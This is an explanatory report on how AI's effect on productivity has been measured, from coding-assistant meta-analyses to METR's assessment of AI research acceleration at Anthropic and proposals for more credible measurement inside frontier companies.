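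Much of the gap between Anthropic's eightfold rise in code and the factor of 1.14 to 1.42 at the company that set out to double its output seems to come from measuring different things. Anthropic's figure is a raw rise in lines of code, while the other is an estimate of AI's effect on pull requests. The second company's raw output rose 2.09-fold and its median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which together imply a roughly 3.6-fold rise in lines per developer. This is approximate, because it combines an average with a median, but it cuts the gap from at least 5.6-fold to about 2.2-fold. The rest could come from Anthropic's longer period, its different staff and work, or wordier code.

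Differences between people and tasks are harder to separate. *Vibe Coding* conjectures that AI's gains are real on new code and shrink or reverse on mature projects, but notes that no study it covers was designed to test this. At the company with the doubling target, adoption raised output by 44% in newer repositories and 12% in older ones, which offers some support. Experience may matter too. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and found that junior developers seem to gain more. For senior developers, some papers found smaller gains and others none, but one found that only experienced developers benefited.

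Better tools also explain part of the disagreement. Between METR's two trials, the estimate for the original developers rose from 0.84 to 1.22, a factor of 1.45. If the errors in the two trials are independent, the 95% interval for that factor is roughly 1.05 to 2.0, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But some developers and tasks are missing from the follow-up, which makes the size of the improvement unreliable.

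The way researchers collect and report results adds bias. Wittig and colleagues found that 71% of results based on people's perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. Some questionnaires cannot record harm, because a developer who disagrees that AI has improved her productivity may mean that it made no difference or that it slowed her down.

### How meta-analysis works

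A *meta-analysis* statistically combines the results of several studies. The simplest version assumes that all the studies estimate the same true effect and differ only by chance. It weights each study by 1/SE², where SE is the standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. If one study finds a gain of 10% with a standard error of 2 percentage points, and another finds 40% with a standard error of 10, the weights are 1/4 and 1/100. The pooled gain is then about 11%, close to the more precise study's 10%.

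That makes sense if the second study's result differed only by chance. If AI really helped its participants more, a *random-effects* model is more suitable, because it allows the true effect to vary between studies. The weights become 1/(SE² + τ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. In this example, the usual method puts τ at about 20 points, which makes the weights nearly equal and raises the pooled gain to 23%. This figure estimates the average effect across settings and may not match the effect in any particular one.

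Researchers call real variation between studies *heterogeneity*. They often report I², the share of the variation in results that chance does not explain. An I² of 99% means the results vary far more than chance would explain, but researchers need τ, the standard deviation of the true effects across studies, to tell how large the real differences are.

A random-effects model cannot make up for studies measuring different quantities. Suppose a developer finishes coding tasks twice as fast, merges only 20% more pull requests because reviewers are busy, and tells a survey that she is three times as fast. The average of 2, 1.2 and 3 is about 2.1, but it doesn't measure anything about her work. A review would report a higher or lower average depending on how many surveys and output counts it included. Wittig and colleagues found 187 different measures in the 45 papers they reviewed and concluded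 that a statistical meta-analysis was not currently feasible.

### What the meta-analyses found

Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, collected 45 studies of many kinds of work, including coding, advertising and short stories, and converted 1,161 estimates from 41 of them into percentage changes. Their preferred average is a gain of about 17%, with an I² of 99.9%. A model that assumes every study has the same true effect gives 1.5% on the same data, because a few very precise estimates near zero dominate the average. A simple random-effects model gives 18.9%. The preferred model also accounts for the similarity of estimates from the same study.

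Converting everything into percentages makes the estimates look more comparable than they are. A creativity score that rises from 5 to 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 has improved by 20%. If the scale ran from 1 to 11 instead, the same scores would be 6 and 7, and the improvement would be 17%. Coupé and Wu estimate a gain of 22.5% for quantity measures and 8.0% for quality measures, though the difference could be due to chance.

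A narrower analysis, by Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, covers only programming and leaves out self-reports. It pools 16 estimates from 14 productivity studies and finds an effect of 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.58. The unit is Hedges' *g*, the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, so AI improved the typical outcome by about a third of a standard deviation. I² is again 99%. Since τ² is 0.22 and the standard error of the average is 0.13, the true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie within

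0.33 ± 2 × √(0.22 + 0.13²) ≈ −0.6 to 1.3

A manager who reads only the 0.33 might expect a moderate gain, but this range runs from substantial harm to a very large benefit.

The effect (*g*) was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Maier and colleagues conclude that gains diminish in realistic settings. That may be right, but *g* could exaggerate the contrast. Suppose AI saves 20 minutes on every task. In a laboratory where everybody does the same task and times have a standard deviation of 25 minutes, *g* is 0.8. At work, where some tasks take minutes and others take days, the standard deviation might be 200 minutes, and *g* would be 0.1.

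The choice of outcome also affects the result. Maier and colleagues prefer commits to lines of code when a study reports both, so their analysis uses the 3% rise in commits from He and colleagues' study of Cursor rather than the 29% rise in lines. This sensibly avoids counting verbose code as productivity, but using lines of code would have raised the open-source figure.

Maier and colleagues also note that the pooled effect stayed stable as they added newer studies, and suggest that model capability may not be the main driver of gains. This is weak evidence about current tools because their literature search ended in December 2025, most of the studies tested code completion or chatbots, and a running average that includes every old study changes slowly. The newer studies also include more fieldwork, which could have hidden an improvement.

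### Missing studies

*Publication bias* arises when researchers or journals are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones. A small study has to find a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if nonsignificant results stay unpublished, small published studies will show larger effects than big ones. Maier and colleagues found this pattern, but a method for estimating how many studies are missing estimated that none were. Small studies are also often laboratory experiments, where effects may be larger, and the data aren't enough to tell whether this or publication bias explains the pattern.

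Coupé and Wu tried to correct for publication bias by predicting what a perfectly precise study would find. The average gain fell from 16.7% to 7.4% when they assumed that the bias grows in proportion to the standard error, but stayed at 16.7% when they assumed that it grows with the square of the standard error. Following a common rule, they prefer the second correction and conclude that publication bias is not a major factor. That conclusion is too confident, because two standard corrections give estimates that differ by more than a factor of two.

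Some results are missing because papers don't report enough detail. Maier and colleagues excluded 29 papers on productivity or learning for this reason, more than the 23 they included. They wrote to the researchers behind otherwise eligible papers, but nobody supplied the details they needed.

Neither meta-analysis tested whether results depend on who paid for the study. Wittig and colleagues found no clear difference between peer-reviewed papers and other reports, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of funding, because vendors can also publish in journals. With 14 studies, it would also be hard to separate the funder's influence from the effects of date and setting.

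### Who supplied the tools, data and money

GitHub supplied the tool, the funding and some of the researchers for Peng and colleagues' trial. The trial measured the time needed to pass twelve visible tests. This measure suits a code-completion tool and doesn't capture how easy the code is to maintain. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) considers GitHub's trials rigorous but advises readers to give vendor-funded findings less weight. It also flags McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI.

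In the trials that Cui and colleagues analysed, Microsoft supplied the tool, and the three employers supplied the developers and the records. Peng and Demirer worked on both papers, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first. Pull requests are a reasonable outcome measure, but the researchers registered the trials afterwards, so outsiders can't confirm that they chose this measure in advance.

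METR, which had no tool to sell, paid developers about $74,000 for roughly 490 hours of work in its first trial. Its design choices also affected the result, because it recruited experts working on large projects they knew well, where AI may help least, and measured time but not effort.

A company can also have a commercial interest in reporting bad news. *Vibe Coding* reports that Faros AI's records of 22,000 developers show completed tasks up by 33.7% and code-review time up by 441%. Faros AI sells software for tracking engineering work, so companies worried about the increase in review time are potential customers.

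Vendor studies are still valuable. An outside group could afford METR's trial, but only employers can randomly assign a tool to thousands of staff and supply years of their records. Vendors also know which model each person used. Some publish unwelcome results. Google reported an interval that included no effect, and Anthropic reported a trial in which AI users learned less. Cui and colleagues also disclosed the abandoned Accenture trial.

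These cases show that vendors don't suppress every disappointing result. Nobody outside the companies knows how many they do suppress.

### The materials-discovery paper

In November 2024, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described an AI tool that suggested recipes for new materials to 1,018 scientists at an unnamed American company. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* (2025), the paper reported 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. It appeared to be the large experiment the field lacked, one that followed AI's effect from ideas to products. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service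 cited it.

In May 2025, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* stated that the university had no confidence in the research or in the "provenance, reliability or validity" of its data. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who had praised the paper, said nobody should rely on its findings.

*An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a Wall Street Journal article by Dugan and Lahart, describes how the doubts began. In January 2025 the computer scientist Charles Elkan wrote to the two professors. He thought the tool was too advanced for the date given, and wondered why a company would keep such a valuable system secret. He knew of only two American materials companies with so many scientists, Corning and 3M. Both later told the newspaper that they had not run the experiment or shared data. The student told classmates that he had real data but had faked the agreement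 to use it.

Several ordinary checks could have exposed the problem. The most direct was for someone other than the author to ask the company whether the experiment had taken place. A university or journal can do this in confidence, even if the paper doesn't name the company. A second researcher could have inspected the original files. Comparing drafts would also have raised questions, because the number of research teams fell from 421 in April 2024 to 221 in September, and AI's share of idea generation fell from over three quarters to 57%.

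Statistical checks would have been less useful, because invented data can have small standard errors and a convincing pattern. A meta-analysis would then give the invented data a large weight. Coupé and Wu's list of studies does not include the paper.

### Safeguards

Preregistration means publicly recording the main outcome, sample size and analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering result afterwards. If a tool has no effect and a company tests twenty independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one significant improvement. Preregistration would not have stopped the materials paper, since people can register experiments that never take place.

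Released data let other researchers find mistakes and try different assumptions, as TFD did with METR's follow-up. Companies often can't release employees' records, but they could give an independent analyst access to them and publish the code and summary statistics that later meta-analyses need.

Before they know a trial's result, companies should also commit to publishing it. A contract could let outside researchers publish without the vendor's approval, except that the vendor could have confidential details removed. A public register could list every trial, including those the company stops early, with the date its results are due. Some journals already accept studies based on their design, before researchers collect the data.

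## What has been measured inside frontier AI companies

The most direct evidence on AI research comes from inside AI companies, where outsiders can check very little. So far it consists mainly of staff surveys, statistics on how researchers use AI agents, and one outside assessment, by METR, of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic ran one survey about Claude Opus 4.5 and another about Opus 4.6, each with fewer than 20 people. For Opus 4.5, heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x, so a few must have given very high numbers. The company later surveyed 130 people, whose median answer was 4x.

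Chance affects the median much less in the larger poll. If 18 people answer a survey, the 95% interval for the median runs from the fifth-lowest answer to the fifth-highest. With 130 people, it covers only about the middle fifth of the answers. But a bigger sample doesn't remove the biases in self-reports.

Anthropic relied partly on the Opus 4.6 survey in its February 2026 risk report, which argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research and development. METR reviewed that argument and thought the survey was weak evidence for it because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and its framing was poor. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

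A yes-or-no question about whether a model could replace a researcher is too coarse to measure uplift, because the answer can be "no" whether uplift is 1.1 or 5. A unanimous "no" from a small group is also weak evidence. If none of 16 randomly chosen people says yes, up to 17% of the whole staff could still think so. Anthropic's summary also counted one missing answer as a "no", and one answer is more than 5% of a sample this small.

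METR also objected that the argument overlooked how AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, led it to agree that the risk was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the risk report also relied on internal test suites and on monitoring for signs of acceleration, neither of which was public.

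### OpenAI's usage figures

In September 2026, OpenAI published statistics on its researchers' use of coding agents. The best-known is that agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) takes this to mean that agents do three days' work for every day a researcher works. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the figure measures running time in eight-hour units, not discoveries or productivity. A single agent running around the clock adds three agent-workdays a day.

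OpenAI also reported that researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. The number of experiments is a closer measure of research output than running time, but it can also rise because a company has more computing power, and OpenAI names growing compute as a confound. The extra experiments may also be less valuable if researchers previously ran only the most promising ones. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these figures because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

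OpenAI's November update, as reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), put agents' success rate without human help at 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

These rates cover only the tasks researchers chose to give agents. If researchers come to trust agents more and give them harder work, the success rate could stay the same while agents become much more useful. The rates also leave out the time people spend on failed attempts. OpenAI had announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with a 46% success rate on much shorter tasks, because the intern works under human direction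 and the 46% counts only tasks completed without help.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the November data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length predicted from benchmark scores. The predicted length is 33 times the length observed inside OpenAI and 41 times the length observed inside Google. The two lengths come from different methods, so the exact ratios mean little, but a gap this large is hard to explain by method alone. The gap is a good reason to be cautious about any measure of research progress that relies on benchmarks.

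OpenAI divided the November measures into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs include lines of code and experiments, although these measure throughput, and a capability index for OpenAI's models. A capability index comes closer to measuring overall acceleration, and METR used one as its main public evidence on Anthropic.

### How METR assessed Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far of AI's effect on a frontier company. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR examined whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any acceleration AI had caused.

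The assessment ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw employee surveys, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

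This was much more access than outsiders usually get, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it exceeded METR's expectations. But METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but acknowledged that criticizing Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies.

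Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

### Estimating a change of pace

METR's public case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index, designed by Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. In its basic form, it assumes that

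expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Analysts fit these values to all the known scores at once, so they can rank two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. According to the guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal and public data, so the two indexes' scores are not directly comparable.

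The method works badly when benchmarks are too easy. When α is 1, a model 3 points above a benchmark's difficulty scores about 95% and one 4 points above it scores about 98%, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in estimated capability. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

To find out whether progress has sped up, analysts plot each model's index score against its date and fit a line with a bend in it:

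score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t₀) + error

Here t is time and t₀ is the date of the bend. Scores rise by b points a year before t₀ and by b + c points a year afterwards, so the acceleration is (b + c)/b. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend on METR's chart as about 29 points a year. If the earlier trend was about 15 points a year, the acceleration is 29/15 ≈ 1.9.

METR's main estimate is 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the past year brought almost as much progress as the two years before it. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from several choices that an analyst has to make.

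The estimated acceleration depends partly on how the index spaces out task difficulty. An index has no natural unit, so nobody can observe whether the step from 140 to 150 is as large as the step from 150 to 160. If the steps at the top of the scale were only two thirds of their nominal size, the recent slope would be about 19 points a year instead of 29, and the acceleration would be only 1.3. When METR varied its assumptions about difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

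The estimate also depends on which models are included, and it falls to 1.4 with models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look steeper than it was, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. The public data don't show which explanation is right.

Analysts also have to decide when the bend occurred. If they pick the date after looking at the scores, they tend to pick one that exaggerates the change. In a separate analysis of whether AI capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI used a statistical criterion to decide whether a bend was justified and where to put it. The criterion rewards a close fit but penalizes extra parameters. Epoch AI also compared the bent line with a straight line and several smooth curves.

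### A jump or a lasting acceleration

A one-time jump in scores can be mistaken for a faster underlying pace of progress. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, and one unusually good model adds an extra 7. Scores rise by 22 points that year, about 1.5 times the usual amount, then go back to rising by 15 a year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out a one-time jump at Anthropic's Mythos models with no change of pace. He grants that someone who saw only the public models could argue for one. In METR's analysis, the scores of unreleased models also made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump. METR dated each model by the day most employees could use it, so it could include models that the company never released.

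Progress may have both jumped and sped up. When dprkay had a model refit the chart with both a jump and a change of slope, leaving out the smaller Sonnet models, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Moving the start of the faster trend to ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview gave a ratio of 1.69. dprkay thinks progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2 times. The chart has few points and their errors are large, so these refits are inconclusive, but they show that a reasonable analyst could get a figure well below 1.9 from the same chart.

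Mowshowitz compares METR's result with earlier estimates in documents that Anthropic published alongside its models. The estimated speed-up was 1.5 or more in the document for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later one. This suggests that the estimate rises with newer models, as one would expect if the acceleration is lasting.

### Why the slope cannot identify the cause

A bend in the line in late 2025 could have come from AI agents speeding up the work, Anthropic hiring many more researchers, or somebody finding a better training method. METR needed evidence about each of these to attribute the change to AI.

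Growth in the index has sped up before for reasons unrelated to AI assistance. Epoch AI found that the best scores across the industry began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the change. It roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

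In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the commentator nostalgebraist uses this to object to METR's reading. The 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration at the time. Each company's pace seems to have roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore be the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier.

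The public evidence doesn't decide between the two explanations.

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in computing power for training, but a better training method could raise scores without it. METR also accepts that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Its claim about AI mainly concerns why progress was still so fast in October 2026.

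METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration in that period, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If 80% is right, the pace would have risen to 1.2 times the old one without AI, instead of doubling. Lifland and colleagues therefore infer a multiplier of 2/1.2 ≈ 1.7. If AI caused only half of the increase, the multiplier is 2/1.5 ≈ 1.3.

The interviews that METR could quote support a large role for AI but don't show how large. One researcher said that with AI, colleagues were testing far more of their ideas, including experiments they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to code. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay counts two of the eleven quoted researchers as mentioning hiring, while a third preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. The company's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed.

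METR reports that AI working without human help could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw early signs that this might change. Most of AI's effect in October must therefore have come from helping people. METR also found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

### The redacted evidence

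Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR could say where it had done so and whether a finding depended on the removed information. METR disclosed that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore can't check the 80% figure, and can check the doubling only through AECI.

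METR writes that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Publishing it would let others check METR's judgement, but they might still be about as unsure of the answer.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is that the details could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. When a British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with the report but would not give the committee the unredacted version.

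The company supplied the data, so its agreement adds little independent support. Its reason for secrecy is plausible, because competitors could use an account of what speeds up AI research. But that is a weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a second group of reviewers who would keep it confidential and could at least report whether they reached the same conclusion.

### The August risk report and the twofold threshold

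METR had also read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, so it could compare what the company believed with what it published. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling matters because of the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

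METR is right about this. If an estimate of 1.97 were as uncertain as the AECI slope, the true value would have a nearly even chance of being above 2. Anthropic had reasons to lean towards a lower figure, and "not yet" may have been its honest best guess, but readers could not tell from that phrase how close the judgment was.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

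By November, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks the company has already crossed it. Whether it has depends partly on the baseline. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much, while METR's was the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If that was a slow period for Anthropic, which METR considers possible, progress could now be twice as fast and still fall short of the threshold.

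### Working back to researcher uplift

METR's assessment concerns overall acceleration. Cotra works backwards from it to estimate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers, in three steps.

Like Greenblatt, she assumes that AI speeds up progress in algorithms but not the growth of training runs, so algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She estimates that they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. The 2.5 matches Greenblatt's assumption that algorithms account for two thirds of progress, since ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2.

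She then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5 instead of Greenblatt's 0.55. The uplift to labour must therefore be the square of the acceleration in algorithmic progress, or about 4 to 9.

Finally, she allows for diminishing returns, which mean that researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. She guesses that the necessary uplift after several months is about 10, though she thinks it could be substantially higher or lower.

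The result depends heavily on how much of the acceleration AI caused. The table uses Greenblatt's figure of two thirds and Cotra's exponent of 0.5. It leaves out the last step.

| AI's effect on overall progress | Required acceleration in algorithms | Implied labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.7 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.3 |

METR's central guesses are that the pace doubled and that AI caused 80% of the increase, which corresponds to the third row. Kwa's estimate of about 2.5, which he inferred from the eightfold rise in merged code, is close to the second row. The two estimates could both be right, because Kwa used data from the second quarter of 2026 and Anthropic's internal models had improved by October.

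Cotra finds it striking that her figure of 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. But they voted by emoji, their answers may include Cadillac tasks, and METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's back-calculation also has such wide margins that it would have looked consistent with a poll result of 5.

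The calculation also assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it can't be used as evidence that it did. If hiring or a new training method explains more of the change than METR believes, the implied uplift falls quickly, and an uplift of 2 or 3 would be enough to explain the rest.

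## What a credible measurement inside a frontier company would require

METR's assessment of Anthropic did not settle how much of the acceleration AI caused or whether outsiders could check the answer. METR had to work mostly from existing records. A company that planned a measurement in advance could do better on both.

### Choosing the quantity and the baseline

The company should write down what it will estimate, for which period and relative to which baseline, before anyone sees the data. Two published definitions of acceleration show how much the result depends on these choices.

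| | Doubling, in Anthropic's July 2026 policy | Threefold acceleration, in METR's 2025 forecasting pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Fastest pace over at least three generations of models without much help from AI | Average pace from 2018 to 2024 |
| Unit | Aggregate AI capabilities | Effective compute |
| Test | Progress at twice the baseline pace, observed or expected | Six years' growth within some two-year period before 2029 |
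| Cause | AI is plausibly responsible for much of it | Any |

Anthropic's example has ninefold annual growth. Doubling that pace would produce 81-fold growth in a year. Tripling it for two years would produce 729-fold growth each year, or more than 500,000-fold in total.

The two definitions are closer than their multiples, three and two, suggest, because they use different baselines. Suppose effective compute grew by 0.8 factors of ten a year from 2018 to 2021 and by 1.2 a year from 2021 to 2024. Tripling the average pace of 1.0 would require 3.0 a year, while doubling the fastest sustained pace of 1.2 would require 2.4.

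METR's fixed dates make it harder to choose a convenient baseline, but nobody can confirm a two-year acceleration until it has lasted two years. The definition also needs a way to compare models so far apart in capability that no single benchmark suits both. METR imagined a panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. Although the definition was carefully worded, METR saw signs that some of its 18 forecasters had understood it differently.

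Anthropic's definition can give an earlier warning because it allows for expected progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. In a document dated the day before, the company judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called this judgment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Nobody can check a forecast when it is made, so a company should report observed and expected progress separately and later publish how the forecast turned out.

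Baselines can also change. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy used the 2018–2024 pace as the baseline, while the July version uses the fastest sustained pace. In the example above, the change raises the requirement from 2.0 to 2.4.

A baseline meant to show progress without AI should also end before AI contributed much. Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. METR's baseline ran until October 2025, so its last eight months may include some help from AI, which would make AI's total effect look too small. Ending the baseline in 2024 would avoid this but leave fewer models for estimating the pace of progress without AI.

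### Recording the inputs

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far companies have automated AI research and the effects of that automation. Six are especially useful for estimating uplift. Chan and colleagues assigned the ratings.

| Measure | Feasibility | Commercial or personal sensitivity | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and seniority of researchers, by team | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Funding and strategy also affect hiring |
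| Researchers' time, by activity | Moderate | Low to moderate | Software misses thinking away from the screen |
| Computing power, by use | Moderate to high | High | Companies may classify the same work differently |
| Computing's share of research spending | High | Moderate | Larger training runs also raise it |
| Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | A gain does not reveal its cause |
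| Defects in AI-generated work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Existing checks may catch people's errors more easily than AI's |

Computing's share of spending, which Chan and colleagues call the *capital share*, is the easiest to calculate:

capital share = computing costs for research / total research spending × 100

Computing's share of a company's spending should rise if AI takes over work that people used to do, but it can also change for other reasons. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else, a share of 80%. Spending another $10 billion on computing would raise the share to 90%, whether the computing was for AI agents or for one larger training run. If the price of computing instead halved while the company's use of it stayed the same, the share would fall from 80% to 67% with no change in automation.

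Recording how much computing power goes to each use helps to separate these cases. Suppose the company's own use of AI agents takes 5% of its computing power and customers' use takes 40%, and a year later the figures are 15% and 45%. Internal use has risen from an eighth of customers' use to a third, which general growth of the business would not explain.

A company could also use its capital share to test Greenblatt's formula for the pace of research, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. If the budget counts AI agents as labour and leaves out large training runs, the formula implies that a company dividing it optimally would spend 45% on computing for experiments, whatever the price. If the share kept rising, the exponents would probably not be constant, unless a chip shortage had kept the company from buying as much computing power as it wanted.

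Time records show what share of their time researchers spend coding, which Kwa had to guess. Chan and colleagues suggest using AI software to classify what is on a researcher's screen. They would count it as strong evidence of automation if researchers shifted from writing code and designing experiments to instructing AI and reviewing its output.

With records from before and after adoption, a company could also calculate how well code substitutes for other work. Suppose coding, including time spent directing agents, took 50% of researchers' time in 2024 and takes 60% now, and set-task experiments show that coding has become four times as fast. The ratio of coding time to other time has risen from 1 to 1.5. In the CES formula, this ratio rises by a factor of 4^(σ−1), so σ is about 1.3 and researcher uplift is about 2.1. If coding had fallen to 40% of their time, σ would be about 0.7 and uplift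 about 1.9.

Headcount is harder to interpret. Automation may eventually reduce it, but Chan and colleagues expect people to become more valuable before full automation, so a company could hire quickly while AI does more and more of the work.

The company should also log each experiment: who or what proposed it, how much computing power it used, and whether the result changed how the company trained a later model. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing the computing power that goes to AI-designed and human-designed experiments, and counting the improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship. If a company goes from 100 experiments a month to 300 but adopts 15 ideas instead of 10, the 1.5-fold rise in adopted ideas is a better guide to its research output than the threefold rise in experiments.

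Most of these measures show automation only after it has happened, and they can change little even when the pace of research changes a lot. Chan and colleagues describe a company that has automated everything except setting the research direction. Its records would show heavy automation but perhaps no acceleration. Automating that last task could greatly speed up research while barely changing the records. A company should therefore keep testing new models on the work that people still do.

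### Varying access by chance

None of these records shows what researchers would have done without AI. To estimate that, the company needs some people to have better AI than others for reasons unrelated to their work. It can arrange this each time it has a new internal model.

Suppose a company has 60 research teams of eight people. When a new model is ready, the company gives it to 30 randomly chosen teams, while the other 30 keep the previous model for six weeks. It repeats this for the next three releases, choosing 30 teams at random again each time. After each six-week period, senior researchers from elsewhere in the company, who don't know which model a team had, judge how many weeks of the team's earlier work would equal its new results in value. A year later, the company checks these judgements against the ideas it adopted.

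Suppose that, after adjusting for past output, about two thirds of teams fall within a factor of 1.4 of their expected result. If a new model raises output by 20%, this design would give a 95% interval from roughly no gain to a 43% gain after one release. With four releases, the interval for the average gain would run from 10% to 31%.

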